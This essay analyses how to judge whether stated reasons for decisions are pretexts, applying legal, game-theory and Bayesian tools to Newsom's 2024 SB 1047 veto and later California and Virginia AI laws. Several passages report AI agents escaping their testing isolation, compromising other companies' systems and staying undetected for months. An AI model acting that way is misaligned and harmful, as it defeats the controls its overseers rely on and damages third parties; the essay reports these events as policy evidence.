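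In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the Supreme Court considered what follows when an employer's stated reason for firing someone proves false. Roger Reeves was 57 and had worked for the company for 40 years when it fired him, saying he had kept poor attendance records. He offered evidence that his records were accurate and that the time clock often failed. The company's explanation also changed. On the day of the firing, Powe Chesnut, a director, blamed Reeves for failing to report an employee's absence on two days when Reeves was in the hospital. At trial the company's president, who was married to Chesnut, accused Reeves of falsifying records, but the company had evidence only of errors. Chesnut had also once told Reeves that he was so old he "must have come over on the Mayflower".

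A jury found for Reeves, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because it thought that disproving the company's reason was not enough. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the jury. Jurors may infer discrimination from a false explanation together with the basic facts of the case, since people who are dishonest about something important often have something to hide, and the employer is in the best position to give its real reason. But they don't have to infer it, because the employer might have had a legitimate reason that it didn't state, as the UNC School of Government explains. For instance, a company might blame an employee's records rather than admit that it was short of money. It could also have made an honest mistake about the records.

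Someone who disproves a governor's or a company's reason may likewise conclude that it was a pretext, but doesn't have to. Disproving the reason also does little to identify the hidden motive. Reeves's jury had only one suspected motive to consider and separate evidence for it, but a governor who gives a false reason might be hiding a donor's request, a deal with legislative leaders, or a quarrel with the bill's author.

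### Five signs, and their innocent explanations

Judges in these cases relied on signs that outsiders can also look for, though each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example from the cases | Possible innocent explanation | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting explanations | Reeves's employer moved from one unreported absence to deliberate falsification | New facts emerged, or the first statement was only a summary | Earlier speeches, letters and drafts |
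| Comparators treated differently | The company put only Reeves on probation, though a younger supervisor had nearly the same productivity | The cases differ in a way that is not public | Similar bills signed, or similar commitments kept |
| Departure from normal procedure | Commerce officials went looking for another agency to request the question | An unusual problem needed an unusual process | The decision-maker's own rules and past practice |
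| Timing | Ross began work on the question months before the request | He already favored it on its merits | Dates of meetings, donations and product launches |
| Contradiction by internal records | The policy director set out to "find the best rationale" | An aide's words may not reflect the decision-maker's thinking | Court filings, public records and leaks |

A long search will turn up some of these signs even when the decision-maker is honest. Suppose critics look for 50 kinds of suspicious detail, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing in an honest agency's files. They have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. Critics should therefore report how much they searched and what they failed to find.

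### Why a stated reason alone is weak evidence

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it, it commits nobody to anything, and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than a receiver and wants a somewhat different decision from the one the receiver would make with the same knowledge. The sender cannot credibly report the exact truth, so in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

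Suppose a company knows what a safety rule would cost it. Legislators know only that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 million, and they will soften the rule according to the cost they expect. The company wants them to believe a figure $10 million above the true one. Legislators can't take its figures at face value, because it would then add $10 million each time. The best the company can do is send one of two messages, "low" for costs under $30 million and "high" for costs above that. Legislators who hear "low" expect a cost of $15 million on average, and those who hear "high" expect $65 million. The company switches messages at $30 million because, at that true cost, it would like legislators to believe $40 million, which is equally far from $15 million and $65 million.

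The switching point is $50 million minus twice the amount by which the company wants to exaggerate. If that amount is $25 million or more, the switching point falls to zero and legislators learn nothing from what the company tells them. This is why a receiver has to read advice in the light of the adviser's bias, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) put it.

Motives are harder to check than costs. Opponents with a hidden motive can write that a bill costs too much, just as sincere opponents do, and they have a strong incentive to do so. Specific, checkable claims deserve more weight than general ones, because critics can test an itemized estimate and a false statement can bring penalties under California's SB 53 or securities law.

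### A worked example

Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a reason that is easy to give should do little to change a reader's mind. The updated odds equal the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under one explanation as under its rival.

Imagine 200 opponents of a safety bill, half of them sincere and half pretextual. Ninety percent of the sincere opponents and 80 percent of the pretextual ones object to its cost. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, so raising this objection lifts the probability that an opponent is sincere from 50 to only 53 percent. The bill's sponsors then remove the cost, perhaps by having the state pay for compliance. Of those who objected to the cost, 20 percent of the sincere opponents and 80 percent of the pretextual ones still oppose the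 bill. This second ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25, so the odds that one of these remaining opponents is sincere fall to 1.125 × 0.25, or about 0.28 to 1.

| | Sincere opponents | Pretextual opponents | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Object to the cost | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Still oppose the bill once the cost is gone | 18 | 64 | 22% |
| Stop opposing it once the cost is gone | 72 | 16 | 82% |

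Opponents' later actions are much better evidence of their motives than their written reasons, which are easier to fake. An opponent who uses cost as a pretext can easily write that a measure costs too much, but has to give up their real aim to act like someone who sincerely objects to the cost.

### Does opposition end when its stated ground is removed?

The Justice Department faced a version of this test when the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of meeting the department's stated need. The department refused, though an agency that mainly wanted better data would have had reason to listen. Thomas replied that the Bureau's staff openly wanted to talk the department out of its request, so department officials could have expected the meeting to be pointless. The refusal is still evidence against the stated reason, but it would be stronger evidence if the Bureau had offered data that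 clearly met the need.

The test works only if the amendment fully removes the stated objection. An opponent who thought $50 million was too much may sincerely think $30 million is too much. An opponent who gave three reasons at the start can consistently stand by two of them after the amendment resolves the third. A new objection is more suspicious if opponents raise it only after the old one is resolved, unless the amendment created the new problem.

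The end of opposition also doesn't prove that it was sincere. Sponsors might cut a bill's cost by dropping its outside audits. A company that had complained about the cost but really feared what auditors would find would then withdraw its opposition, just as a sincere company would. The clearest test removes the stated ground for opposition and leaves the rest of the measure unchanged.

### Objections to putting numbers on motive

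The inputs are guesses, because nobody has counted how many sincere opponents give way when a cost disappears. If half of them continue to object instead of a fifth, the probability that an opponent who still objects is sincere rises from 22 percent to 41 percent. A reader who was 80 percent confident of an opponent's sincerity at the outset, and accepts the original figures, ends at 53 percent. The 22 percent therefore doesn't measure anyone's honesty, but the calculation helps two readers who disagree find out whether they differ about the starting odds or about how sincere opponents behave.

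Multiplying several likelihood ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence adds new information. If a newspaper report and a senator's speech both rely on the same leaked email, counting them separately overstates the strength of the evidence.

Another objection is that groups have no single motive. Suppose that three members of a nine-person board oppose a risk report because of its cost, three oppose it because it would embarrass management, and three support it. The board rejects the report six to three, in a statement that mentions only the cost. If the cost disappeared, the first three would switch sides and the report would pass, but it would also pass if the embarrassment disappeared. The rejection therefore depended on both motives. Calling the statement either sincere or pretextual would be wrong for three of the six opponents, so the board's motives are best described as mixed.

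People also deceive themselves. An executive whose bonus depends on a product launch may come to believe that a safety test is unscientific, and say so in private emails. A court comparing those emails with the public explanation would find no contradiction. But if researchers fixed the test, the executive might find another flaw and believe in that one too, which would make the first objection look like a pretext.

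## California's 2024 veto of SB 1047, tested against later events

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and stayed in office for more than two years afterward. In 2025 he signed a lighter law on the same subject, and in 2026 he asked for proposals that went further than the bill he had rejected. Some of the reasons in his veto message would have applied to these later decisions too, so readers can compare them with what he did.

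### What the bill required, and who fought over it

SB 1047 covered AI models that took at least 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models that another company had spent at least $10 million developing or modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The Los Angeles Times specified that this requirement applied to models under the developer's direct control, which would exclude copies that other people had downloaded. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reports that developers would also have had to publish safety protocols and submit to outside audits. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier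 Models, would have overseen developers, who would have been liable for catastrophic harms.

People disagreed about how burdensome the bill was. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported it, argued on thezvi that it mainly required developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify. Its president, Mark Surman, warned in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* that a developer could do all the proper safety tests and still be liable after someone else modified the model and caused harm. Both descriptions can be right, because a developer could publish a plan at little cost and still face open-ended liability, which might be very expensive.

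The bill passed both chambers of the legislature easily. Google opposed it, and so did eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, who wrote to Newsom on August 15. Zoe Lofgren led the group, which also included Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as deepfakes. They expected the bill to endanger California's economy with "very little public safety benefit". They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users do with their products.

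The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the bill's co-sponsors supported SB 1047. The California State Senate published their statements after the veto. The center had earlier collected signatures for a warning about existential risk from AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed. Signing did not commit either of them to supporting SB 1047.

Parts of the congressional letter resemble Newsom's veto message, in which he also described AI as "still in its infancy" and contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "specific, known risks". This is weak evidence that the letter influenced him, because these arguments were common and he might have held them anyway. A difference between the two texts is more informative. Newsom's most prominent objection was that the bill covered too few models. None of the opponents in Roll Call's account made that complaint; they thought the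 bill asked too much of the developers it did cover.

### Small models and false security

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The claim about coverage is roughly factual, and the claim about danger is a prediction. Together they support a broader bill rather than no bill, because regulating large models does not make small ones more dangerous.

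Newsom could not widen the bill himself, but he could have signed it and asked legislators for a second law on small models, much as Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments. His veto message did not discuss this option. The Supreme Court found the same gap in the reasoning of NHTSA, the road safety agency, when it used the faults of detachable seatbelts to justify dropping airbags as well.

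Supporters of the bill doubted that this was his real reason. Kelsey Piper, a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that it makes sense to single out the most expensive models because this keeps the rules off start-ups. Michael Cohen, another supporter, noted that Newsom could have contacted the bill's author at any time to say it didn't go far enough. Only weeks before the veto, Newsom had warned that the bill might have a "chilling effect". A person can worry both that a bill will deter small developers and that it will miss small models, but extending the bill to small models would deter small developers even more.

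Newsom's case for vetoing the bill over its incomplete coverage depended on his prediction that it "could give the public a false sense of security". A partial law might do more harm than good if people thought the problem was solved and relaxed other precautions, but Newsom gave no evidence that they would. The same objection would apply to many of the 17 AI-related laws he signed that season, since a law against deepfakes, for example, leaves most other dangers of AI untouched.

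Events after Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025 give little support to the prediction that a partial law would make people complacent. SB 53 has similar gaps in its coverage, yet *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described growing public alarm about AI in September 2026, the year the law took effect. A series of serious incidents probably caused the alarm, so this doesn't prove that partial laws never make people complacent. It does suggest that any complacency SB 53 produced was too weak to last once those incidents occurred.

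### Where people use a system

Newsom next objected that the bill took no account of whether an AI system works in "high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. This describes the bill accurately. Whether a law should regulate uses or models depends partly on a value judgment about who should carry the burden and partly on where the danger arises.

Newsom overstated the bill's reach when he added that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill required the developer to take care with the model as a whole. As Mowshowitz replied, it did not restrict functions at all, so a company could have used a released model to answer customers' questions without any new duty for that use.

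This objection supports a different kind of law, which might well be stricter. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed heavy regulation of AI, warned that it could lead to more rules like one California already had, which made would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI. He thought extending such rules was a bad way to run an economy. Mowshowitz agreed, and said rules on use would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, because people can use a capable model for any purpose once they have it.

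A later incident exposed another weakness in rules that cover only high-risk uses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests that measured how well models with reduced safeguards could hack. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such rules could easily have missed these models, because nobody had put them to work in a hospital or a power station, whereas SB 1047's duties began before training. The incident counts against Newsom's view of where the danger lies, though it doesn't establish that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in.

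### Evidence and innovation

Newsom also wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He was right that the science was immature, as the members of Congress had also pointed out. How much evidence a state should have before it acts is a value judgment. If the argument is sound, it supports waiting, so it is at least a reason for a veto, which the complaint about small models is not.

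Newsom explained fairly well what evidence was coming. He cited guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing and his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure. On the day of the veto, he also announced a group of experts to advise the state. But he gave no dates and didn't consider what might go wrong in the meantime. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a dangerous gamble.

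The demand for evidence is a reason to hesitate over liability for disasters that nobody yet knows how to prevent, but a weak one for rejecting process rules such as requiring developers to publish their safety protocols. Published protocols would have given the experts something to study.

Newsom gave the fewest words to his remaining argument, half a sentence saying that the approach came "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. Whether the bill would have slowed innovation is a prediction, and how much slowing is acceptable is a value judgment. He didn't estimate the slowdown, although others had published forecasts. Supporters replied that the $100 million threshold already spared smaller companies, but Surman's point about liability suggests that people who build on large open models might still have suffered. Of the five arguments, only this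 one clearly favors a veto over a stricter or wider bill, or over a short delay.

### What Newsom conceded

Newsom agreed with Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe, enforceable consequences. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and that California had a role in national security. He thought a law for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

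With these concessions, Newsom gave up two arguments that other opponents relied on, that the danger was hypothetical and that Washington should deal with it. He then had to show that this bill was worse than waiting for a better one. That position is coherent, and it committed him to following up with an alternative. Wiener was not reassured, and said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

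Mowshowitz thought the complaint about coverage was plainly insincere. He listed three likelier causes of the veto: worry about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. The first is an ordinary policy reason, and it appears in the veto message. So if Mowshowitz was right about it, Newsom disclosed this motive but gave it far less prominence than it deserved.

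### The experts' answer

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the experts published in June 2025, took no position on any bill, but several of its conclusions bear on the veto message. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised the state to keep them under review and to replace the metric itself if a better one turned up. This supports Newsom's point that a fixed compute threshold can go out of date, but it does not support rejecting a bill for having one.

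The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also took a broader view of evidence than Newsom's message implied. It said that evidence-based policy can draw on modeling, historical comparison and adversarial testing as well as harms that have already happened. As an example, it noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of serious danger from AI had grown since the veto, and had grown again in the three months between their draft and final report. They cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from companies' own reports,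 which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

Newsom chose the group's three leaders. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic by November 2026. His later job is weak evidence that the earlier report was biased, and its findings did not reflect well on Newsom, who had commissioned it. He had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading, and the report described growing risks from the largest developers' models.

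### SB 53 as a test of the stated reasons

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold, so it still leaves out small models. This suggests that leaving them out was not the decisive fault of SB 1047. SB 53 drops the $100 million cost test, which brings in cheaper models that use that much computation, but it reserves its main duties for developers with high revenue. A start-up that spent $100 million on a dangerous model and had little revenue would therefore face lighter duties under SB 53 than under SB 1047. Coverage also doesn't depend on where people use a model. SB 53 does include a yearly review of the threshold, which fits Newsom's wish for a law that could keep up with the technology.

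The larger changes were to what developers must do. The California Legislature's *SB 53* omits SB 1047's outside audits, shutdown requirement and Board of Frontier Models. It requires incident reports and risk assessments and protects whistleblowers, but the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislators, describes the existing requirements as focused largely on public reporting.

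| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million, and some modified versions | Models over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Baseline standards for all AI companies, with some duties only for large systems |
| Safety plan | Developer writes, publishes and follows it | Large developer writes, publishes and follows it | State sets the standards |
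| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Not required | Developer must be able to do it, and the state can order it |

Suppose a governor who had vetoed SB 1047 because of its coverage would have had a 20 percent chance of signing SB 53, and one who had vetoed it because of its burdens an 80 percent chance. These figures are guesses, but with them the signature would favor the burdens explanation by four to one, and a reader who began undecided would end up 80 percent confident of it. If the experts had persuaded Newsom that thresholds were unavoidable, the first chance might be 40 percent, and the reader would end up at 67 percent. Wiener's choices also support the burdens explanation. He had every reason to work out what Newsom would sign, and he cut the duties but still left small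 models out.

On a more charitable reading, Newsom might have accepted a crude threshold in a law with light duties but objected to the same threshold in a law with heavy ones. A rule aimed at the wrong targets does little damage if it only requires paperwork, and much more if it brings audits and liability. His phrase "stringent standards" fits this reading. But the weight of the duties would then be essential to his objection, and he would have asked for lighter duties in his veto message instead of warning that the bill covered too little.

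SB 53 also counts in Newsom's favor. He had promised to work with legislators on a law, and he signed this one within a year. Mowshowitz had expected the experts to lead Newsom toward rules on particular uses, but SB 53 regulates large models. Ziosi and co-authors describe its purpose as producing evidence to guide later policy, a sensible first step for someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to justify stricter rules. On this record, the demand for better evidence seems to have been part of his real reasoning.

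### The order of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). The order imposed no new safety rules on AI companies, although CalMatters announced it as doing so. It gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. It also set deadlines for carrying out two laws on independent auditors that Newsom had just signed. The recommendations had to cover auditors stationed inside large developers' laboratories, independent checks of safety frameworks, a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang reported that some of these measures had been in the bill Newsom vetoed.

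Newsom gave his reasons in the order: people had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents had defeated companies' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes going undetected for months. A kill switch would not have helped during those months, because someone has to notice a problem before they can shut anything down. This is a reason to doubt how much SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have achieved alone.

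The resulting proposals go beyond the vetoed bill. The press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state standards, mandatory outside testing, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies. An employee of the testing organization METR had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, so an audit can also create a false sense of security.

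Newsom's use of one statistic also changed. In the veto message, he cited California's being home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in urging careful regulation. The Governor of California (2025) repeated the figure when the expert report came out. In the 2026 order, it appears alongside a claim that California's laws have proved regulation to be "fully compatible" with economic growth. An unchanged count of companies can't prove that, especially since SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and it didn't show that SB 1047 would have hurt growth either.

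### Have small models become the greater danger?

Newsom's prediction about small models can be read in two ways. He may have meant that a small model would one day be as dangerous as the large models of 2024. This is plausible, because Bommasani and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of performance was falling, citing DeepSeek R1 as an example. If that continues, models below the threshold will eventually reach any fixed level of danger. The proper response is to update the threshold, as SB 53 allows.

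The other version is that small, specialized models would be as dangerous as the largest models of the same period. The known incidents do not support this. The agents that broke out of their testing environments in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, and the warning signs in the 2025 report came mostly from the same few companies. SB 1047 targeted developers of this kind.

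The lack of known incidents involving small models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because such incidents are less likely to be recorded. Large developers test their models heavily and now have to report some incidents to the state, while a small company might never find out that its specialized model had helped someone design a toxin. Still, two years on, the prediction has not come true in the form that would have justified the veto. Even if it had, the large models would have needed rules as well.

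### Evidence or industry consent

Newsom may have changed his position because he learned from evidence. In 2024 he thought the dangers were too poorly understood for heavy rules, in 2025 he signed a law that would reveal more about them, and in 2026 agents escaped and attacked other companies. Or he may have objected to the burden on industry all along and looked for a respectable way to say so.

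These explanations overlap more than the two sides tend to admit. Newsom could have vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of its burden on industry and later sincerely changed his mind, since even someone who cares a lot about that burden should accept a heavier one when the danger turns out to be greater. In the cost-benefit test, the harm the rules might prevent could have grown while their cost stayed the same. A more useful question is whether he changed his position in 2026 because the risk had grown or because the industry had stopped resisting.

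The timing can't settle this, because both happened at once. Kuang reports that several industry leaders endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown the week before the order. Newsom cited company leaders who were inviting stricter regulation, and OpenAI was also urging governments to act. The public was frightened, and Newsom was a likely candidate for president in 2028. A governor would probably have issued this order whether he was following the evidence, the industry or the polls. The order is therefore much weaker evidence about Newsom's motives than SB 53 is.

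The two laws on auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026 don't help us choose between the explanations either. One creates a system for certifying organizations that can check AI models, and the other creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. But Newsom was still asking for advice on whether to require developers to use such organizations, so he had not yet accepted the burden that SB 1047 would have imposed. However, he could sign only the bills that legislators sent him.

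A strict bill that the leading developers opposed would be a much better test. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November proposals and that Newsom planned another order to prepare state agencies for them. But a new legislature takes office on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call any special session on the subject. Becerra has promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. Newsom may therefore never have to decide whether to sign such a bill, and a departing governor gives up little by recommending one.

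Records from 2024 could also help show whether the lead argument in the veto message was sincere. It would look sincere if Newsom's staff asked Wiener that summer to include smaller models, and like a pretext if they asked only for weaker audits and less liability. Drafts of the message might show whether the passage on small models was there from the start or was added after the decision. On the public evidence, the burden on developers was probably the main reason for the veto, the demand for better evidence was sincere but secondary, and the complaint about small models probably made no difference to the outcome.

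### The limits of one case

This verdict depends on an unusual run of events. Newsom received a second bill with much the same coverage within a year, and a series of alarming incidents followed a year after that. Most vetoes aren't followed by events like these. Someone reading only the 2024 message could have shown that its lead argument was a poor reason for a veto, but not that Newsom would later sign a law with the same fault. The case also attracted attention partly because its reasoning looked so odd, so it isn't evidence of how often governors give such reasons.

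One governor's record also can't show which of his circumstances mattered, because the evidence, the industry's position and his political prospects all changed together. Separating them requires a comparison with other decision-makers who faced a similar measure under different pressures, starting with Hochul in New York. Her complaint about the RAISE Act was that its duties were too vague, while Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 concerned small models, yet she ended up with a law much like California's SB 53. Both governors may have been settling on what the industry would accept, or Hochul may simply have thought it sensible to match a law that the same companies already had to follow.

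## Other American vetoes and repeals compared

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed bills on children's use of chatbots and on automated firing, and in September 2026 he signed new versions of both. Earlier in 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill on the use of AI in important decisions about people, and President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI.

Readers can compare Newsom's reasons against the new versions, and can also compare the decision-makers across cases. If people with different politics give the same reason for rejecting very different measures, it is probably a stock reason and weak evidence of why any of them acted.

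### Two attempts at a law on children's chatbots

Companion chatbots imitate a friend, a partner or a therapist. Assembly Bill 1064 would have barred companies from offering one to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists that behavior, which includes encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, and flattering a child at the expense of facts or safety. The bill passed the Assembly 60 to 8 and the Senate 31 to 6, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

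Newsom objected that the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, when teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. Hours earlier, Newsday reported, he had signed a lighter law, Senate Bill 243, which requires companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. He also promised to work on a further bill in 2026. He could have signed both of the 2025 bills. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the bills' legislative sponsors supported each other's measures and hoped both would become law.

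His objection had some merit. A language model can produce almost any text, so no company could honestly promise that its chatbot was incapable of giving harmful advice. The bill's opponents pointed out that tips on healthy eating, though harmless to most children, might encourage an eating disorder that a child had not mentioned to the chatbot. The legislature's analysis confirmed that the bill would cover some general-purpose chatbots.

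But the bill counted a chatbot as a companion only if it remembered personal details, asked unprompted questions about feelings, and kept up a conversation about the user's private life. It would not have covered a homework tutor that never asked about feelings. "Total ban" was therefore an exaggeration, though a cautious company might have shut minors out anyway to avoid arguing about the definition in court.

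Newsom kept his promise in September 2026 by signing Senate Bill 1119. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the June version, which required companies to take measures against harmful behavior rather than basing the rule on whether a chatbot was capable of it. That version also included duties that AB 1064 lacked, such as yearly outside audits, notices to parents, and default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the signed law includes time limits and alerts to parents.

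SB 53, which followed SB 1047, kept the narrow coverage that Newsom had objected to but dropped the heaviest duties. SB 1119 did nearly the reverse, dropping the standard he had objected to and adding duties. A governor who only wanted to spare companies trouble would have had little reason to sign SB 1119.

However, some of the industry had changed its position too. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). It then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. They abandoned the measure after other child safety groups objected, but SB 1119 built on its framework and OpenAI supported the bill. Other companies opposed the bill for longer. The California Chamber of Commerce's letter to senators, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called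 it an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless it was amended. If lobbying caused the 2025 veto, OpenAI's support might explain the 2026 signature just as well as the new drafting does.

Two other laws that Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119 also help test his reason for vetoing AB 1064. One requires social media companies either to remove "addictive" features, such as endless scrolling, for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto because it thought the bill would amount to a full ban for that age group. Newsom's complaint about AB 1064 was similar. The other law imposes a four-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

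So Newsom has no general objection to keeping children away from a technology. His stated reason is still consistent if he believes that general chatbots teach teenagers something useful that toys and endless feeds do not. His veto message supports this interpretation because it emphasizes learning to judge what AI produces. He may also have become more willing to accept bans after eleven more months of public alarm about children's mental health. His objection to AB 1064's breadth was probably sincere, but he overstated it.

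### The workplace bills

Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). Newsom vetoed it on the same day as AB 1064. According to HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to businesses using harmless tools, and wrote that the bill did not address actual misuse.

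Its successor, SB 947, contains the same ban on firing or disciplining people by software alone, so that ban was probably not his objection. Its notice requirement is narrower. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), employers who rely primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the system's output and must then notify the worker. A business that uses software only to plan shifts would not have to send this notice.

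Industry still opposed this bill. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and called the definitions too broad, a criticism similar to Newsom's of SB 7. But Newsom had another incentive to sign. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions had told him their support for any presidential run would depend partly on nine AI bills, seven of which he signed.

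Together, the two pairs of bills rule out more explanations than either pair does alone. Industry consent might explain the chatbot law but not SB 947, and union pressure, which might explain SB 947, does much less to explain a law about children. Newsom's stated reasons fit both, since each new bill fixed at least part of the fault he had named. But the theory that a likely presidential candidate was giving worried parents and workers what they wanted also fits both. The method also works only for bills that are reintroduced, and EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup* covers six bills that he vetoed in 2025.

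In September 2026, Newsom vetoed the two union bills, which would have protected health care workers. On the same day, he signed rules that let doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgment when AI tools are involved in patient care. He also signed a requirement that developers of such tools take reasonable steps against bias. He therefore cannot have objected to all regulation of AI in medicine, and the signed laws are the obvious ones to compare with the vetoed bills. If Newsom objected to interference in how hospitals use AI, for example, he would have to explain why the interference in the signed laws is acceptable.

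*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives a purpose for each group of laws Newsom signed that day. The workplace laws, which also require employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, are meant to put people at the center of technological change. A law that makes gene synthesis companies check their customers is meant to keep dangerous biological tools "out of the wrong hands". These purposes explain why someone might want the laws, but not why Newsom preferred them to the two bills he rejected.

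### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's House Bill 2094 would have regulated "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Andrews explains in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that developers would have had to disclose their systems' risks and limits and try to prevent discrimination. Organizations using those systems would have needed a plan for managing the risks or an accepted industry framework.

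Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025. He wrote that many laws already protected consumers, that the bill's "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry, and that it would burden small firms without large legal departments. He also cited safeguards and a team of experts that his administration had set up, but these covered the state government's use of AI, while the bill applied to private companies.

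The complaint about small firms is a good reason to exempt them. Newsom can only sign or reject a bill, but a Virginia governor can send one back with proposed amendments, and Youngkin chose not to. His veto is therefore stronger evidence of opposition to the whole approach than a Californian veto would be. An amendment might have failed, since the bill had passed by only two votes in the Senate and four in the House, but he had little to lose by proposing one.

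The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed the veto for the opposite reason. It thought the bill had too many loopholes to protect anyone. Support for a veto therefore doesn't show that people accept the reasons given for it.

### The federal revocation

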